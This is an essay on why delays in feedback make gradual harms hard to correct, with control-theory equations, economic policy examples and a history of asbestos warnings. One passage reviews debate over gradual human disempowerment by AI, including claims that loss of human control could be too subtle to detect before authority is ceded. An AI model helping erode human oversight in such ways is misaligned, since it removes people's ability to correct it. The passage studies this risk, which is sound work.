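# Feedback Delays and Human Misperception of Dynamic Systems in Correcting Slow Harms

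## What correcting by error requires

Error-driven correction means changing course after observing a gap between a result and an aim. Thermostats, drivers and central banks work this way, as do most regulators, who act once somebody has found a problem. Its known weakness is delay. When the gap shows late, or the remedy takes long to work, a person can respond sensibly to every reading and still end up far from the target. Control engineers developed the theory for machines, and researchers in management and public policy later applied it to firms and governments. The theory is especially relevant to harms that build up slowly, since the usual plan is to deal with them as they appear.

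A shower has most of the parts needed for correcting by error. Suppose a long pipe runs from the tap to the shower head, so the water warms half a minute after the bather turns the tap. The heat in the pipe is a *stock*, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, like water in a tub or carbon dioxide in the air. A *flow* is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. Here the inflow is hot water entering at the tap, and the outflow is water leaving at the head. When the bather feels cold water, he turns the tap towards hot, which brings the temperature closer to the one he wants. This is a *correcting loop* (engineers call it negative feedback). In a *reinforcing loop*, a change causes more change in the same direction. Two bathers who share a small boiler can produce one. When the first opens his hot tap, the second's water cools, so she opens hers, which cools his water and leads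 him to open his tap further.

The same pipe causes two delays. If somebody in the kitchen draws off hot water, the bather does not feel the cold until half a minute later. This is *detection delay*, the time between a change in the world and its recognition by those who could act. He then turns the tap, and another half-minute passes before he feels any benefit. This is *response delay*, the time between recognition and the full effect of the corrective action. *Gain* is how strongly he reacts to a given error. A bather with high gain turns the tap a long way even when the water is only slightly too cold.

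In an invented example of how these combine, the water is at 20 °C, the bather wants 38, and every ten seconds he turns the tap enough to close a third of the gap he feels. If the water responded at once, his turns would shrink as he neared 38 and he would never pass it. With the same rule and gain but a half-minute delay in the pipe, he makes three full-sized turns before anything changes, then two smaller ones as the warmth arrives. At his sixth check the water is exactly 38 and he stops. But the tap is now set for 44, and the water reaches that temperature twenty seconds later. This is *overshoot*, which means passing the target because action continues after enough has been set in motion.

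Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, described in Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system* a London hotel shower that took at least a minute to respond and swung from hot to cold and back as she adjusted it. Whether a delay is too long depends on how fast the system changes. A year's delay is short for a forest but ruinous in an epidemic. *Leverage Points*, a summary of her list of ways to change a system, therefore measures delays against the rate of change.

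Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, put the bather's task in general form. John Sterman, a management scholar at MIT, considered a manager who wants to hold a stock at some level but can only alter the flows. The stock changes by inflow minus outflow. The manager replaces expected losses and then adds a correction each period:

correction = α × (wanted stock − actual stock)

Here α is the share of the gap that the manager tries to close each period, so it is the gain. The bather's α was one third. Sterman gave two reasons for using this rule. First, without the correction term a manager does not control the stock, and shocks move it at random. Second, the loop tolerates poor settings, because more responses follow if the first is too weak, and later corrections undo one that is too strong. A manager can therefore use the rule without knowing the system in detail. This is a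 large part of the appeal of trial and error in public life, where such knowledge is usually missing.

### Slow, sudden and small harms

A *slow harm* is one whose damage accumulates over years in steps that each look small. A field that loses 2 percent of its remaining topsoil every year will lose a third of its topsoil in twenty years, though the farmer could easily have blamed any single year's loss on weather. A landslide that removes the same third in one night is a sudden harm. Everybody knows about it by morning, but nobody had time to correct anything while it was happening. Erosion leaves plenty of time for correction, but the farmer sees very little that would prompt it.

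Suppose that ploughing also blows dust onto the neighbours' windows. The dust washes off and is no worse in the twentieth year than in the first, so this harm is merely small. In the first year the dust may well bother people more than the erosion does, so the early size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it will build up. That depends on whether the damage adds to a stock, and whether anything drains that stock as fast as it fills.

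### The case for trial and error

Learning by error has several defenders, and slow harms seem to leave time for it. Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that learning from error and recovering is usually a better strategy than prevention, though he allowed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A control engineer writing for Purdue University suggests the feedback loop as a possible template for handling technology's effects on society, which would mean measuring them, comparing them with the desired outcome, and acting. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made an older version of the case in 1959, when he favoured small changes from the existing state of affairs, with the affected parties continually adjusting to one another. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that he thought this would prevent the more serious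 mistakes of central planning. They also note that such small changes can have large cumulative effects, which is close to the definition of a slow harm.

Applied to gradual harms, the argument needs four premises:

Premise 1: The harm shows while it is still small.

Premise 2: The people who decide read the signal rightly.

Premise 3: Their response is well sized and well timed.

Premise 4: Their ability to respond survives the wait.

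Conclusion: People can leave a gradual harm to trial and error, and correct it when it appears.

The premises need not hold perfectly. A correction that comes somewhat late or goes somewhat too far may still be preferable to prevention. But the conclusion does not hold if any one of the premises fails badly, and each can fail in a different way.

The claim that the harm shows while it is small depends on the size of the harm when someone recognises it. A long enough detection delay can make that harm large even if the yearly loss is small. Suppose the farmer recognises the erosion after fifteen years, when 26 percent of the soil has gone. If he then needs ten years to change how he farms, and the loss continues at the old rate until he has finished, the total reaches 40 percent.

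People can misread data even when it is prompt and accurate. The most relevant mistake here is *stock-flow failure*, which means wrongly inferring how a stock will change from its inflow and outflow. If the farmer cuts the yearly soil loss from 2 percent to 1, a chart of yearly losses shows a large improvement, but the field still has less soil every year. Anyone who mistakes that improvement for a recovery will stop conservation efforts too early. Sterman's broader term, *misperception of feedback*, covers the failure to account for delays, accumulations and the effects of one's own earlier actions.

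Response delay can make the response the wrong size or badly timed, especially when the gain is high. Sterman illustrated this with two everyday tasks. The first is hammering a nail, an example he took from the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram. The carpenter looks to see whether the nail stands above the board, strikes it if it does, looks again, and stops when the head is flush. This routine works very well because each blow takes effect immediately, the carpenter sees the result immediately, and the nail does not come back out of the board.

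The second task is ordering dinner in a restaurant. Each time the waiter passes, the diner checks whether he is still hungry and orders a meal if he is. He remains hungry until food arrives, so he keeps ordering dinners until the first one reaches the table, when the rest are already on their way. He follows the same routine as the carpenter, but the routine fails here because it leaves out the *supply line*, meaning corrections already ordered or begun that have not yet taken effect.

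Sterman knew that nobody behaves like this in restaurants. He pointed instead to cooks who burn a meal because the coils of an electric range stay hot after the range is off. The supply line can also be hard to see, as in a market where participants don't know each other's plans. Whether people take account of it in a given situation is an empirical question, which Sterman studied in the laboratory.

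Monetary policy is another example. In 1967, the economist Milton Friedman complained in *Newsweek* that the Federal Reserve failed to allow for the delay between its actions and their effects, according to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Friedman quoted a Fed governor who had said that the Fed would form policy day by day, in the light of conditions as they emerged. That approach works well when effects are immediate, as when hammering a nail. It seems less suited to interest rates, which affect the economy after a long and variable lag, because current conditions may not yet reflect the Fed's earlier decisions.

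The last requirement is the ability to respond, which both delays can weaken by giving other processes time to work. One such process is a reinforcing loop in which thinner soil produces a smaller crop, a smaller crop leaves less money for terraces and hedges, and the soil thins faster. A similar process occurs in politics. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it, so that by the time people know which controls would be desirable, those groups obstruct them.

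This is the second half of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. Early on, people can still steer a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow. If he was right, the premises about early signs and surviving ability are in tension, because waiting for evidence also reduces the ability to act on it. But the dilemma need not always hold, since waiting also brings knowledge and sometimes cheaper remedies. The outcome depends on whether understanding grows faster than control declines, which may vary by technology.

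Collingridge still supported trial and error. As Genus and Stirling report, he wanted societies to avoid decisions that they cannot take incrementally, and to prefer technologies whose mistakes cost little and can be found and fixed quickly. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, because they are slow to change when a decision turns out to be wrong. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objected that ease of correction is itself expensive. The expense depends on what monitoring costs, what errors cost when they occur, and how long they take to fix. The objection seems fair, but it mostly shifts the question to funding. A society that wants to rely on correction has to pay for the conditions that make it possible before it knows whether it will need them.

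The historical record also doesn't settle whether the premises usually hold. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies, such as toxic chemicals and nuclear power, had produced no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls, and whether the reason was luck or deliberate protection. If it was luck, the record offers little support for trial and error, and if it was protection, some of that may have been precaution taken in advance, which is a different strategy. Counting catastrophes is also a poor way to find slow harms.

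### Where the argument is in use now

This argument now features in a dispute over AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state by increments, and the natural reply is that people would notice and take it back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociological version of that reply. He finds reinforcing loops but no correcting ones in the two gradual scenarios he examines, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly met organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. He concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, so the history is better evidence that people notice than that their response succeeds. Others doubt that people would notice in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead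 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) disputes the premise that people would still be able to respond. It argues that each cycle that bypasses humans weakens the capacity of institutions to exercise judgment, until people can no longer contest the decisions of AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as requiring both the loss of influence and the permanent absence of realistic means to restore it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, so handing work to AI systems is consistent with either side's view. The sides disagree about whether the means of taking that work back would still function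 by the time anyone wanted to use them.

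## What delay does to a correcting loop

The simplest correcting loop with a delay has one error and one rule. Let x be the error, k the gain and τ (the Greek letter tau) the total delay, which is the detection delay and the response delay added together. Then

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which the error changes. The right side shows that this speed depends on how large the error was τ years ago, and the minus sign means the correction pushes the error back towards zero. Because the equation includes only the total delay, learning of a harm a year sooner steadies the loop exactly as much as finding a remedy that works a year faster.

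If corrections act without delay, the error shrinks towards zero and never passes it, however high the gain. With a delay, the outcome depends on the gain k multiplied by the delay τ. This product is roughly the number of full corrections the corrector starts before the first one has any effect, so if kτ is 2, he orders enough to close the gap twice.

To find where the behaviour changes, try a solution that grows or shrinks at a constant rate λ, so that x = e^(λt). Substituting this into the equation gives λ = −k e^(−λτ), and writing z for λτ turns that into

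z e^z = −kτ

The error can decline at a steady rate only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, because z e^z never goes below −1/e for real z. When kτ is larger, every solution for z is complex, so the error oscillates. The swings stay the same size only if z is purely imaginary. Substituting z = iω into z e^z = −kτ gives ω sin ω = kτ and cos ω = 0, and the smallest kτ that satisfies both is π/2, about 1.57. The swings fade when kτ is below π/2 and grow when it is above.

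Suppose that k is 0.5 per year, that the error has stood at 100 units for some time, and that the first corrections take effect in year 0. Solving the equation one delay at a time gives these results:

| Total delay | kτ | Course of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 years | 0.35 | 36 units after 1.4 years, 9 after 2.8, never passes zero |
| 2 years | 1 | zero in year 2, −50 in year 4, +24 near year 9, then fades |
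| 4 years | 2 | zero in year 2, −150 in year 6, +208 near year 14, then grows |

With the four-year delay, the error is gone in year 2, but corrections keep arriving until year 6. The correction that arrives in year 2 responds to the state four years earlier, when the error was still 100, and those that arrive over the next four years also respond to times when there was still an error. Together they move the state 150 units past the target. By the time the corrector sees no error, the excess corrections are already in the supply line.

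A short delay can even help a little. With the 0.7-year delay, 9 units remain three and a half years after the corrector first responds, compared with 17 with no delay, because each correction responds to an older and larger error. The bather in the shower, who corrected a third of the gap every ten seconds with a thirty-second delay in the pipe, had a kτ of about 1, which is in the middle range, so he overshoots but eventually gets a comfortable shower.

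Lecture notes from UC Irvine work through the same equation and find the same sequence of smooth decay, fading oscillation, a steady cycle and growing oscillation. Control engineers reach the π/2 limit by asking how the loop responds to an error that rises and falls in a regular wave, and how late the correction arrives relative to that wave. In this loop an oscillation sustains itself when the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, which happens at kτ = π/2. *Frequency Domain Design*, a chapter of a control textbook, suggests a safety margin of 60 degrees of the cycle where robustness matters, which for this loop means keeping kτ below about 0.52. With k at 0.5, that margin limits the delay to about one year, although the loop stays stable up to about three.

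The result assumes that the gain is constant, that the corrector measures the error exactly, that effects are proportional to effort, and that each correction arrives all at once after a fixed delay. The last assumption matters a good deal, because the same average delay does less damage if part of each correction takes effect at once and the rest arrives at an exponentially declining rate. The error then oscillates once kτ exceeds a quarter, but the swings always die out. Delay equations arise as a simplification because people don't know what is physically happening during the delay, according to notes on the subject from the University of Pittsburgh.

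### Harms that feed themselves

So far the error has stayed put unless somebody acted on it. Many harms contain a reinforcing loop, as when thin soil leaves a farmer with less money to protect it. Let a be the rate at which such a harm grows by itself:

dx/dt = a x − k x(t − τ)

With no delay, any gain above a is enough. With a delay, set the swings to constant size as before, which gives a = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ. Eliminating ω gives the longest delay that a gain of k can tolerate:

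longest delay = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, obtain this formula and prove that the tolerable delay falls steadily as the gain rises and is always less than 1/a. Proportional correction can therefore stabilise the harm only if aτ is less than 1, whatever the gain. A quantity growing at rate a doubles every 0.69/a years, so the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

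The reason is clearest at the smallest gain that could work, just above a. When a harm is rising slowly, a reading τ years old understates it by τ times the yearly rise. The correction then falls short by about aτ times that rise. Once aτ reaches 1, the shortfall is as large as the rise that caused it, so the rise sustains itself.

Take a harm that doubles every five years, so that a is about 0.139 per year and the limit is 7.2 years. The formula gives these ranges for the gain:

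| Total delay | Lowest workable gain (per year) | Highest workable gain (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.139 | 1.48 |
| 2 years | 0.139 | 0.70 |
| 4 years | 0.139 | 0.31 |
| 6 years | 0.139 | 0.18 |
| 7 years | 0.139 | 0.145 |

With a one-year delay, the corrector can be wrong about the right strength by a factor of ten and still succeed. With a seven-year delay, he would have to set it to within a few percent, which seems hopeless for a public policy. The practical limit on the delay is therefore much lower than the theoretical one. *Frequency Domain Design* puts it at an aτ of about 0.3 for an engineer who wants a reasonable margin, which is a little over two years in this example. The chapter also proves that any stabilising controller of the usual linear kind must, at some frequency, amplify measurement errors by at least e^(aτ), the factor by which the harm grows during the delay.

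The same chapter discusses the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings whose pitch is unstable without constant correction. A pitch error left alone would double in about 0.12 seconds, and part of the aircraft's dynamics acts like a delay of about 0.08 seconds. That makes aτ about 0.46, and at that value the chapter predicts difficulty in meeting the specifications.

More elaborate controllers can tolerate somewhat longer delays than proportional ones. If the corrector also responds to how fast the error is changing, he can raise the limit towards 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) studied how large a range of delays, starting from zero, a single linear controller with fixed settings can handle. They proved that this range has an upper bound exactly when the system tends on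 its own to grow or keep oscillating. They also say that the design closest to the bound may be too fragile for practical use. A controller whose settings vary over time can exceed this bound.

If the harm merely persists, there is no such limit on the delay, because a gentle enough response can work however long the delay is. Whether a harm has a reinforcing loop therefore matters a great deal. Soil erosion may have one, and so may delegation to AI, if handing over one task makes it easier to hand over the next.

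### Strong and weak responses

Gentle responses are stable, but harm accumulates while they work. Suppose a source keeps adding 10 units of harm a year. If the harm settles, it does so at 10/k units, where the yearly correction equals the yearly addition. With a four-year delay, the corrector can avoid all overshoot only if k is at most 0.092 per year, and at that value the harm settles at about 109 units. Raising k to 0.4 would lower that level to 25 units, but the harm would never settle there because the swings would keep growing. The corrector can also reduce the standing harm by adding a separate allowance for the inflow, as Sterman's manager did when he replaced expected losses. How well this works depends on how accurately the corrector estimates the inflow.

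High gain causes another problem when measurements are noisy. Åström (2020) notes in *Feedback Fundamentals* that feedback may cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system. A regulator who reacts strongly to every annual figure will sometimes tighten the rules because of a sampling error.

Better tuning cannot remove the trade-off altogether either. *Frequency Domain Design* presents a theorem by Bode that applies when the loop's response to fast disturbances falls off quickly enough. It implies that a controller that suppresses disturbances more at some frequencies must amplify them more at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. A policy that suppresses a slow drift more strongly may therefore worsen fluctuations that last only a few years. If the system also tends to grow, the total amplification exceeds the total suppression.

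### Correcting the predicted error

A corrector can avoid part of the trade-off by responding to the error expected when the action takes effect. The best-known design is the Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto Smith introduced in 1957. It runs a model of the process without the delay and bases the correction on the model's output. It also runs the model with the delay, compares that output with the measurements, and uses any difference to adjust the correction.

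In the simplest loop, the prediction is today's error minus the corrections already in the supply line. The corrector with a gain of 0.5 and a four-year delay produced swings that grew without end. If he subtracts the corrections still in the supply line, he orders less each year, and after four years the error begins to decline smoothly to zero. Prediction does not shorten the four-year wait.

The method depends on the model, but in this case it tolerates fairly large errors. The same algebra shows that the loop stays stable at any delay as long as the corrections are less than twice as strong as the corrector believes. If they are three times as strong, the growing swings return with a four-year delay. If they are weaker than he believes, the harm only takes longer to disappear.

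The original Smith predictor doesn't suit self-reinforcing harms, because any small difference between the model and the world grows along with the harm. Kunisch and Rodrigues avoid this by starting each prediction from a fresh estimate of the current state. If the model and the assumed delay are both exactly right, the 1/a limit disappears and the loop behaves as if there were no delay. But the prediction multiplies any error in the starting estimate by e^(aτ). For a harm that doubles every five years and a delay of ten years, that factor is four, so a 10-unit error in today's estimate becomes a 40-unit error in the predicted harm when the remedy arrives. Prediction therefore replaces much of the difficulty of handling the delay with the difficulty of getting the model right, which may be worthwhile for heating pipes but not for a technology that nobody has seen before.

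### When a late policy steadies an economy

Milton Friedman approached the problem of delay through statistics. In *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (1953, reprinted in 1966), he asked when a government that tries to smooth the business cycle succeeds in doing so. Let S be the standard deviation of national income without the policy, P the standard deviation of the policy's own effect on income, and r the correlation between the two. The rule for the variance of a sum then gives

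variance of income with the policy = S² + P² + 2rSP

The policy steadies income only if this is less than S², which requires

r < −P/(2S)

A policy as large as the fluctuations it is meant to offset must therefore have a correlation with them below −0.5 to reduce them. A policy of that size that pushes in the right direction only slightly more often than chance makes the economy less steady. The best size for a policy is P = −rS, which removes a share r² of the variance. With a correlation of −0.6, for example, the best policy is 60 percent as large as the fluctuations and removes 36 percent of their variance. A policy 120 percent as large leaves the variance unchanged, and a larger one increases it.

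In a perfectly regular business cycle, a government policy aimed exactly against the swings can make them worse if it takes effect late. A policy as large as the swings themselves helps only if it is less than a sixth of a cycle late, or less than a year in a six-year cycle. A smaller policy can be later and still help a little, but after a quarter of a cycle even a small policy makes the swings worse. Real business cycles are irregular, which makes the timing harder still.

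Friedman's condition doesn't by itself rule out active policy, because whether a policy meets it depends on how well the policy is timed. He doubted that governments could manage the timing. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), he had already proposed a fixed framework that he thought promised a tolerable degree of short-run stability. A fixed rule removes the time spent deciding, but its effects still take time.

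William Brainard added a reason for caution that applies even without delay. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), he considered a policymaker who doesn't know exactly how strongly the policy works. Suppose that each unit of policy closes b units of the gap on average, with a standard deviation of s, and that the policymaker wants to minimise the expected squared distance from the target. A larger dose closes more of the gap but also magnifies the uncertainty about its effect. The best dose is

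dose = (gap / b) × 1 / (1 + (s/b)²)

The policymaker should apply 80 percent of the dose that would be right under certainty if s is half of b, and 50 percent if s equals b. This assumes that uncertainty about the policy's strength is unrelated to the other shocks to the economy. Uncertainty about those shocks alone would not change the dose.

*Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to decisions over time and finds that gradual adjustment is generally best. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes staff research into whether such uncertainty could justify a slower or smoother response to shocks.

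Brainard's argument is sound on its assumptions, but it applies poorly to self-reinforcing harms because it treats too much and too little correction as equally bad and has no growth term. Controlling a self-reinforcing harm requires a gain above a. If people are unsure how fast the harm grows, cautiously reducing the dose could take the gain below a, and the harm would then grow without limit. In that case, uncertainty may be a reason to respond more strongly, provided the delay is short enough to allow it.

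### What the linear models leave out

These results come from linear models, in which doubling the error doubles the response and nothing runs out. Growing swings in such a model keep growing forever, but real systems usually hit some limit first. *An exact solution for a non-autonomous delay differential equation* (2024) describes how lengthening the delay in the Mackey-Glass equation, a nonlinear model first used for blood cell production, leads from smooth convergence to temporary oscillation, then to permanent oscillation and finally to chaos. A society with a badly delayed response might therefore fall into a lasting cycle of neglect and overreaction.

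Thresholds are a more serious omission. Skogestad, Havre and Larsson (2002), in *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants*, point out that stabilisation may be impossible if it requires more corrective effort than is available. Suppose a government can remove at most 10 units a year of the harm that doubles every five years. Above 72 units, the harm grows by more than 10 units a year, and the government can no longer bring it under control. If its action takes five years to work, the government has to start at full strength before the harm reaches 36 units, even though it may still seem to have plenty of room at that point.

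The equations also treat every state as reversible. Errors of +50 and −50 cancel out, and swings that fade count as a success. But if the error is the shortfall in a fish population, the fishery may collapse during the first swing, even if later swings would have been smaller. Excessive corrections can also be hard to undo, because firms and officials build their plans around them.

These models also leave out politics. The gain k represents a corrector who responds in the same proportion every year, whereas a real government may ignore a problem for a decade and then respond to a scandal all at once. It may also not do what its advisers recommend. Okun (1972), an economist who favoured active policy, argued that its critics had misread the American experience of 1965 to 1968 because actual fiscal policy had diverged from what activist economists recommended. He had a fair point about that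 episode, but if governments regularly depart from the advice, the delays and gains that matter are the ones they actually produce.

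## How long a slow harm takes to be noticed

Detection delay is a single number in the equations above, but in practice it consists of several waits. The first is *latency*, the time between a cause and the damage it does. The damage must then stand out from ordinary variation, somebody has to work out what caused it, and the people who could act have to accept the finding.

Not every harm involves all of these waits. Erosion has almost no latency, because the farmer's soil starts to thin as soon as he ploughs. The delay comes later, while he can still blame the weather. The waits also need different remedies. Better instruments help people see a faint trend, but they cannot speed up a disease that takes forty years to develop.

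### Telling a trend from noise

Suppose a town has about 100 cases of a disease a year, and chance alone typically moves the yearly count up or down by 10. A new cause then raises the expected count by β cases every year. Write σ for the standard deviation of the chance variation, which is 10 here. A statistician would fit a straight line through the yearly counts and test whether its slope differs from zero. With n years of data, the standard error of that slope is about

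σ × √(12/n³)

The cube appears because each extra year adds a data point and also spreads the points over a longer period.

The usual test accepts a trend as real if the slope is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. At this threshold, a record with no trend produces a false alarm one time in twenty (the 5 percent level). For the test to catch a real trend 80 percent of the time, which statisticians call 80 percent *power*, the true slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Since 12 × 2.8² is about 94, solving for n gives

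years needed = (94 σ²/β²)^(1/3)

A slow harm leaves more time for correction only if people can see it during that time. If the count rises by one case a year, β/σ is 0.1 and the wait is about 21 years. If it rises by two cases a year, β/σ is 0.2 and the wait is about 13 years. The slower harm looks milder when the test detects it, at about 121 cases a year compared with 127. But it has caused more extra cases in total, about 220 compared with about 180, because it has gone on longer.

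The conventional 5 percent significance level is strict. Someone who tests only for a rise and accepts a one-in-five chance of a false alarm needs about 15 years instead of 21.

The formula also assumes that one year's noise is independent of the next, which is often untrue. A warm year tends to follow a warm year, for example. Noise of this kind is *autocorrelated*, and it lengthens the wait because it produces runs of high or low readings that look like trends. Each new reading also partly repeats the previous one, so it adds less information. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, found that autocorrelation multiplies the wait by about

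[(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3)

where φ is the correlation between successive readings. If φ is 0.5, the wait grows by 44 percent, and the 21 years become about 30.

The following times are for a 90 percent chance of detecting a trend in monthly environmental records, such as those of ozone and ultraviolet radiation. If the noise is 10 percent of the average reading, a rise of 5 percent per decade takes 16 years to detect when the noise is independent from month to month, and 23 years when φ, the correlation between one month's noise and the next, is 0.5. At the same φ, a rise of 1 percent per decade takes 69 years. The wait is also hard to predict because φ has to be estimated. For one ozone record, the best estimate of the wait was about 14 years, but with only two years of data to estimate φ, the plausible range was 9 to 20 years.

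Changing the instrument halfway through adds roughly 50 percent to the time needed to detect a trend, because the analyst must estimate the jump between instruments as well as the trend. Weatherhead and colleagues show that good comparison data, for instance from running both instruments side by side for a while, can remove much of this delay. The same presumably applies when a government changes how it defines unemployment or redesigns a school exam.

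Detection time also depends on where the measurements are taken. A rise in ultraviolet radiation of 5 percent per decade would take 17 years to detect at a station in Tallahassee and 20 at one in Detroit. But the researchers expected radiation to rise faster farther north, so the rise they expected in Detroit would take 26 years to detect, and the one in Tallahassee 33. All these figures assume that someone is already keeping a record, but for many harms nobody does until someone suspects a problem.

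### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers valued for insulation and brake linings. In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that its dust injured workers, an early warning recorded in *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of histories of hazards. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. In the collection's chapter *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace three diseases over that century, including asbestosis, a lung disease, and mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

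| Disease | Time it takes to develop | Early warnings | Strong evidence | British response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | usually 10 or more years of exposure | 1898 | 1930 | dust rules in 1931, with two prosecutions by 1968 |
| Lung cancer | 20–25 years | 1930s | 1955 | compensation some 30 years later, and only alongside asbestosis |
| Mesothelioma | about 40 years on average | 1940s and 1950s | 1960–64 | tighter controls in the 1980s, full ban in 1998–99 |

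Asbestosis was slow to be recognized mostly because early warnings were not followed up, rather than because the disease takes years to develop. Large-scale mining began in 1879, and factory workers already had the disease by 1898. In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the claim or examined the other workers at the factory. The same year, a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among textile workers, and the authorities largely ignored him too.

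In 1928, new medical reports prompted a proper British investigation, which took about two years. It found asbestosis in 66 percent of workers with at least 20 years in the industry and in none with less than four. An investigation in 1900 would have found fewer people with such long exposure, but it would probably still have found some cases, since Murray's patient had fallen ill after fourteen years. Proof came 32 years after Deane's report, when it could perhaps have come after two. The difficulty of detecting faint trends doesn't excuse the delay, because the disease affected most long-serving workers.

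Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after exposure to asbestos, so it could not have been common in 1906. Once doctors began to look for its cause, they found it quickly. A South African study published in 1960 traced 47 cases and found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease. The disease's rarity helped, because there were few other explanations for it.

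Lung cancer was harder to attribute to asbestos because it is common and smoking was making it more common. Later research found that asbestos alone raised the risk fivefold, smoking alone tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. Among American insulation workers, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up.

Asbestos use kept growing after experts agreed that it caused mesothelioma. Imports into what is now the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, a decade after that agreement, and Britain did not decide on a full ban until 1998. Gee and Greenberg report a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, rather than 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which was not neutral. By this rough estimate, nearly two-thirds of the harm came from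 failing to act on evidence that experts had accepted. The rest would have happened anyway, presumably largely because those people had already inhaled the dust.

Part of the delay after 1964 was easier to justify. Asbestos prevented fires, and in 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that it could save more lives than it endangered. The journal underestimated the deaths, but a ban did require substitutes. These existed for most uses by the 1970s, yet Britain didn't ban asbestos for over twenty more years.

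Latency also made inaction easier to defend. Factories kept reducing the dust, so workers who fell ill in the 1950s had inhaled the dirtier air of the 1930s, and employers could say that conditions were now much better. Nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray had made the same argument in 1906, when he said that employers now took considerable trouble over dust. Less dust probably did mean less disease, but the argument cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and employers can make it at any time. One remedy is to look for leading indicators, which are signs that appear before the disease.

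Healthy old workers also made the work seem safer than it was. A company doctor who visited Canadian mines in 1952 passed on assurances that many workers over 70 were still active there, but he would not have met those who had died or left because of illness. Deane had warned about this mistake in 1898. The British investigation of 1930 probably understated the extent of the disease because it, too, examined only people still at work.

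### Invisible or ignored

These histories suggest a test for telling an invisible harm from one that is visible but ignored. A harm was visible if a competent investigator could have found it at the time, using people and records within reach. By this test, asbestosis was visible in 1906 but mesothelioma was not. If people lose skills after delegating work to AI, the loss could go unnoticed because it is invisible or because it is ignored.

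Research mainly helps with invisible harms. If people are ignoring a visible one, another inquiry can lengthen the delay by giving them a reason to wait. The British Factory Department conducted two more inquiries into asbestos by 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. They probably needed less proof because an insurer who wrongly sees a danger loses some customers, whereas a regulator who makes the same mistake burdens an industry. Gee and Greenberg want regulators to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed harms. That seems right for a disease with a forty-year latency, although the best balance must depend on how much damage the false alarms do.

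Asbestos is an atypical case, so it is better evidence of how long recognition can take than of how long it usually takes. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a follow-up volume, describes the original as covering a selection of hazards. The original's editors chose those hazards with hindsight, and warnings that authorities ignored and that turned out to be wrong would have been poor candidates for inclusion.

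### Collingridge's dilemma

Late recognition does even more damage if Collingridge was right that a technology is easy to control early on, when people know too little about it, and hard to control by the time they know enough. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his explanation that by then the technology has often become part of economic and social life. In terms of the correcting loop, the available gain falls during the detection delay.

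The claim about early ignorance is too general. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often causes harm in old ways. A new engine still emits exhaust, and people can work out what exhaust does without understanding the engine. But nearly all the most contentious environmental problems of the past half-century involved a newly discovered way of causing harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by CFCs, a family of industrial gases. Asbestos caused harm in both old and new ways. Deane listed it among several dusty trades and thought the injuries were what might have been expected, so asbestosis was foreseeable when the industry was barely twenty years old. Nobody had similar grounds to foresee mesothelioma, but dust controls strict enough to prevent asbestosis would also have reduced mesothelioma, so early ignorance was only a partial obstacle.

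The claim about late control describes a tendency, with important exceptions. It fits asbestos fairly well, since producers' cartels slowed the spread of substitutes and Canada challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization. Car exhaust is a counterexample. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments made them cut emissions, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the case for control became easier to win as the problem grew, and better technology made control cheaper. Late control works this way only when the harm is still reversible, as with smog, which clears soon after the exhaust does. A worker who inhaled asbestos remains at risk for decades.

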